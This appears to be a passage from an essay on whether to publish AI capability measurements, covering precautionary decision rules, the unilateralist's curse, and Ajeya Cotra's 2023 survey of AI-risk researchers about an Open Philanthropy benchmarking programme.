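A cautious person might oppose sharing knowledge of AI capabilities even if its expected value is positive. Bringing dangerous AI closer could contribute to irreversible harm, while the precautions that are supposed to follow might not happen. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 legal paper, applies similar reasoning to AI in general. It argues that because the science is unsettled, the threat AI poses to humanity could in theory call for precautionary regulation, and it criticises opponents who treat the uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

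But the speculative gain here is itself a lower chance of irreversible harm. Withholding a result could leave a developer unaware that its model is dangerous, or a government unwilling to act until it is too late. Christiano argued that there is no default "safe" option, because trying to limit public understanding could easily have catastrophic consequences. He also noted that scientists generally presume that more accurate information reduces risk unless there are strong arguments to the contrary. A commenter worried that secrecy would hurt the wrong people, because capabilities researchers actively discuss new developments while safety researchers may not hear about them. Tools like AgentGPT, an early program for running agents, seemed to have surprised many people concerned about alignment. Even so, the commenter thought existing secrecy policies were mostly right for now.

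Bostrom makes the same point about AI development as a whole. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery, because people will keep dying without superintelligence. Counting only the life expectancy of people now alive, he calculates that launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. The 97% figure leaves out future generations. It also shows that the lack of a safe option doesn't settle which option to choose, since one dangerous option can be much worse than another.

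Economists have studied rules for making decisions without credible probabilities. Two of these rules lead to different choices when applied to the invented numbers. The table shows the risk of catastrophe in each case, including the risk added by acceleration.

| What happens | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Publication leads to precautions that work | 16.6% | 20% |
| The precautions fail and cause false reassurance | 21.6% | 20% |

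The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, which is withholding, at 20% rather than 21.6% for publishing. The minimax-regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most by which it could turn out worse than the other option. This rule favours publishing, which could turn out 1.6 points worse than withholding, while withholding could turn out 3.4 points worse than publishing. With only two cases, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming they are equally likely, and people who doubt that precautions work have no reason to accept that assumption.

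What maximin recommends to a cautious person depends on which disasters that person considers. Suppose there is a third case, in which secrecy leads a developer to underestimate a dangerous model, and the risk is 25% if the evaluator withholds the result and 20.6% if it publishes. Withholding now has the worse worst case, so maximin also favours publication. Two people can therefore both appeal to precaution and reach opposite conclusions if one imagines an investment boom and the other an unprepared developer.

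Ordinary decision theory makes this choice of cases all-or-nothing, treating each case as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, let a person count a case as possible to some degree. They propose that if a rule picks the best option for a given case, it should still pick that option when the person gives the case a higher degree of possibility. In their versions of the rules, which weight each case by its degree, minimax regret always meets this condition but maximin often doesn't. That is a reason for cautious people to prefer minimax regret, but they would still have to decide what degree to give each case.

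Precaution favours secrecy in one respect. An evaluator can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one, so it may be worth waiting to learn more. If *q* is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, publishing now removes 0.4 points of risk on average. Learning the value first, and publishing only if it is 45%, would raise the average to 0.6 points. But this assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the benefit of publishing. If it reduces the benefit by more than about 22%, publishing now is better. When capabilities double every four months, a result loses much of its value in half a year. People also may not find out how governments respond to published results until someone publishes them.

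## Who should decide, and what a survey of researchers found

If ten people have an unpublished test result and nine think publishing it would do more harm than good, the tenth can still publish it, and the others can't undo that. Similarly, if several funders could each pay for a research project, it can go ahead even if only one of them thinks it should. The most optimistic person or funder therefore tends to make the decision for everyone.

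### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten funders consider a project that would be harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one funds it is about 65%. This can happen even when every funder is careful and wants what is best for everyone.

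In the paper's model, each of *N* people estimates the project's value as its true value *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one person thinks the project is worthwhile is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person acting alone would approve the project 16% of the time. The chance that somebody approves it rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Good projects don't have this problem, because if some people are too cautious, someone else will usually go ahead.

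The curse works in reverse when anyone can block a project, so letting any one person prevent publication is no more neutral than letting any one person publish. If ten reviewers must all agree before an evaluator publishes a useful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that the result stays unpublished. ARC Evals was in a somewhat similar position in 2023, when it withheld its transcripts because some reviewers had significant concerns.

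### Remedies, and why publication is a hard case

The simplest remedy is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. If they can't, each can allow for the curse privately. A funder should ask what a project would be worth if every other funder had rejected it, since only then would its own approval be decisive. In one of the paper's examples, a funder acting alone should approve any project it estimates to be worth more than zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two funders and 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises that the curse in its original form depends on people failing to reason this way.

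People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or go ahead only if they believe a majority would approve. In the example of the ten funders, even letting the tallest person decide would cut the chance of a mistake from 65% to 10%, and requiring a majority would cut it to about 1 in 7,000. These figures hold only if the funders make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same bad argument, and so approve or reject the project together, the chance of a mistake is 10% whichever method they use.

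Scientists have sometimes managed to act as a group. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Publication is harder to handle because nobody can reverse it, and because consulting others about a dangerous finding may require revealing it. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A small confidential review can help. After two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals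 agreed to screen papers for such information and seek outside advice. An evaluator can also consult people about a general policy before it has any results to reveal, which is roughly what Cotra did.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have usually done good, citing examples such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It warns that a general habit of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought it wrong. But they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past, and that this pressure is weaker in science today.

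Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and considers future AI a case of all three. If Cotra's decision to fund AI measurements had been harmful, no later trial would have caught it, so she had good reason to ask other people first.

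### What Cotra asked

In September 2023 Cotra sent her plan to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She wanted to find out whether most of them would stop the project if they could. Thirty (64%) replied, including Bostrom, who had helped name the unilateralist's curse.

The main question was whether, ignoring opportunity cost, running this request for proposals (RFP) would be positive or negative in the respondent's "all-things-considered view".

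| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

The answers leave out opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the money and staff time could have achieved, so they compare the programme with doing nothing, not with the best alternative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, answered "Positive" but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra could be doing something better.

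"Positive" also didn't require much certainty, only as much as a respondent ever has about disputed questions of AI strategy. Someone who never goes much above 55% on such questions could choose it at 55%. Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't confident the programme would do more good than harm, but was about as confident as he ever was on this subject.

Cotra also asked people what their instincts had been before they thought hard about the idea or deferred to anyone. Sixteen had liked it and 11 had felt torn, so at least nine of the 25 who supported the programme overall had not instinctively liked it. Some may have found good reasons to support it, while others may have given weight to the views of people they trusted.

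### What the money could pay for

Only four people let Cotra publish their written reasons: Kokotajlo, Soares, Oliver Habryka, and the machine learning researcher Jonathan Uesato. Soares answered "No idea" because he doubted that anyone would act usefully on the results.

Habryka leaned positive, but said his answer depended on how much research into more capable agents the programme would fund or encourage. He thought spending $5 million on training frontier language models in a wide variety of game environments would be bad, but that smaller fine-tuning runs, costing less than about $1 million, would probably be fine. He objected only to paying for better agents under the name of measurement.

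The rules mostly met his condition. Open Philanthropy expected grants of $0.3 million to $3 million, which would also have to cover salaries, so a typical grant couldn't have paid for a $5 million training run. It did allow applicants to buy more computing time than they needed to run existing models. The programme also refused projects meant mainly to build better agents. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides from a webinar for applicants, suggested that in some cases researchers could limit the risks by not releasing a benchmark.

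It is harder to tell what the programme encouraged. defun (2024) pointed out in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two of the grants went to professors who also develop agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan. The other was $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based office tasks led by Graham Neubig, a co-founder of a company that builds a programming agent. Max Nadeau, who worked on the programme with Cotra, had said at the webinar that applicants would need to put some effort into a capable agent to show what existing models could do. He also said he expected most of the work to go into measurement.

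The same researchers often do both kinds of work. *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on producing more training data for programming agents, acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. It doesn't identify the Open Philanthropy grant, so we can't tell whether the money came from Cotra's programme. Still, it shows that money from a funder worried about acceleration can end up supporting research that makes agents better.

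Even so, Habryka's condition probably mattered less than it seemed to in 2023. Leading companies have since paid for large reinforcement learning runs, almost certainly spending far more than $5 million, so a few philanthropic grants could have added little. The condition is more useful as a general rule that funders should pay for enough elicitation to make the measurement fair, but not for training whose main result is a stronger agent.

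Uesato answered "Positive" and was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities. He thought they were more focused on safety, easier to interpret and less directly tied to improving AI in general. Developers can learn how to sell a model by testing whether it can do an accountant's job, but a test of whether it can help make a weapon has few commercial uses. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call moved toward tests of dangerous capabilities by asking for benchmarks of abilities relevant to global catastrophes. But the public would learn less from these narrower tests about how soon AI could automate most work, which was one of the things Cotra wanted to know.

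### How much the answers show

The low response rate alone can't overturn the result. If all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the programme, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour and 18 (38%) against. That assumption is extreme, since people don't answer surveys for many reasons, including being busy.

The way Cotra ran the survey is a bigger concern. It wasn't anonymous, and her employer was one of the main funders of work on AI risk. Respondents might have wanted a grant from her employer later, or not wanted to discourage a colleague. Cotra also chose the sample, and her email said she thought the benefits outweighed the harm. One critic, who took no position on the programme itself, argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey.

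If 13 of the 14 people who leaned positive had privately leaned negative, opponents would have outnumbered supporters among those who replied. It is hard to believe that so many hid their view out of politeness, especially as Soares was willing to criticise the plan under his own name. But if everyone who didn't reply was also opposed, only four of the 14 would have needed to hide their view for opponents to outnumber supporters. The result is therefore fairly secure against politeness or non-response alone, but less secure against both together.

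Cotra tried to include academics, company employees, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She also asked respondents to suggest people or schools of thought she had missed, and nobody suggested any. Of the 30 respondents, 25 rated the independence of their own views at 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. But people who have worked on the same problem for years may share the same mistakes. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 30 opinions is only about as reliable as averaging three independent ones. A reader of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* similarly argues that if most of a group take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement adds little to the guru's own opinion.

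One of the respondents was Christiano, Cotra's husband, whose organisation measured AI capabilities. Even if he supported the plan, the share in favour would still be 83% without him. Cotra said that ARC Evals could not apply for money from the programme because of the marriage. This prevented the most obvious conflict of interest, but the team could still benefit in other ways, since Open Philanthropy recommended its tools and task standard to applicants. Open Philanthropy also thanked Christiano and Beth Barnes, who led the team, for comments on a draft of the call.

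A better survey would be anonymous, be run by someone with no stake in the answer, and present the case for and against. It would also ask separately about tasks, scores, transcripts and agent designs, since someone could support publishing some and not others. Cotra asked about a draft of a single programme that she later split in two, so a "Positive" answer doesn't show which kinds of measurement or disclosure the respondent supported.

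Still, the survey is good evidence for what she mainly needed to show, which is that others who worry about AI risk shared her optimism, and so that the unilateralist's curse doesn't explain her decision. It is much weaker evidence that the decision was right.

No later survey appears to have put the same question to a similar group. In GovAI's *New Survey*, which came before Cotra's, 98% of respondents agreed that companies developing advanced AI should test for dangerous capabilities, but a company can do that without publishing anything. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports how far 166 experts agreed, in 2024, with 98 statements about thresholds. Some opinion has been less favourable. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, a forum discussion from February 2026, one participant thought benchmarks probably did more harm than good on average. Another guessed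 that politicians care more about what AI can obviously do, such as write good code, than about its benchmark scores. These comments are too few to show that opinion has changed, but a survey from 2023 can't show what researchers think after the break-ins of 2026.

### Everyone else who bears the risk

If powerful AI is as dangerous as Cotra's respondents feared, speeding it up endangers billions of people she didn't survey. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar case, in which two of the three people who could start a project approve of it, but nearly all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. They suggest it might be morally better to give everyone affected a vote, though they leave the question open.

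They also point out that limiting a vote to people who can act may skew it, since others may have chosen not to gain that ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. Cotra's sample has a related problem, because people who think that AI risk is exaggerated, or that nothing can be done about it, are unlikely to spend years working on it full-time. A vote within an AI company on whether to publish its models' capabilities would probably be even more skewed, since employees gain from the company's success.

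Experience with AI risk is most useful for judging what tests can measure and how researchers will use them. It is less useful for predicting how investors or legislators will react, though the argument also depends on their reactions. It gives no one special authority to decide how much extra danger people should accept for earlier cures, or whether workers should have more time to prepare for automation. A patient with an incurable disease and a healthy young person could agree on every fact about AI and still reasonably disagree on these questions.

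A public vote on each result would be impractical, and voters would need to know something about AI's capabilities before they could decide how much to reveal. An elected government could more realistically set general rules on what evaluators publish, after consulting experts and the public. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* also covers a public consultation on thresholds, and governments could hold a similar one on publication. But national rules would remove only part of the curse. If one country told its evaluators to withhold a result, an evaluator in a more permissive country could still test the same model and publish what it found.
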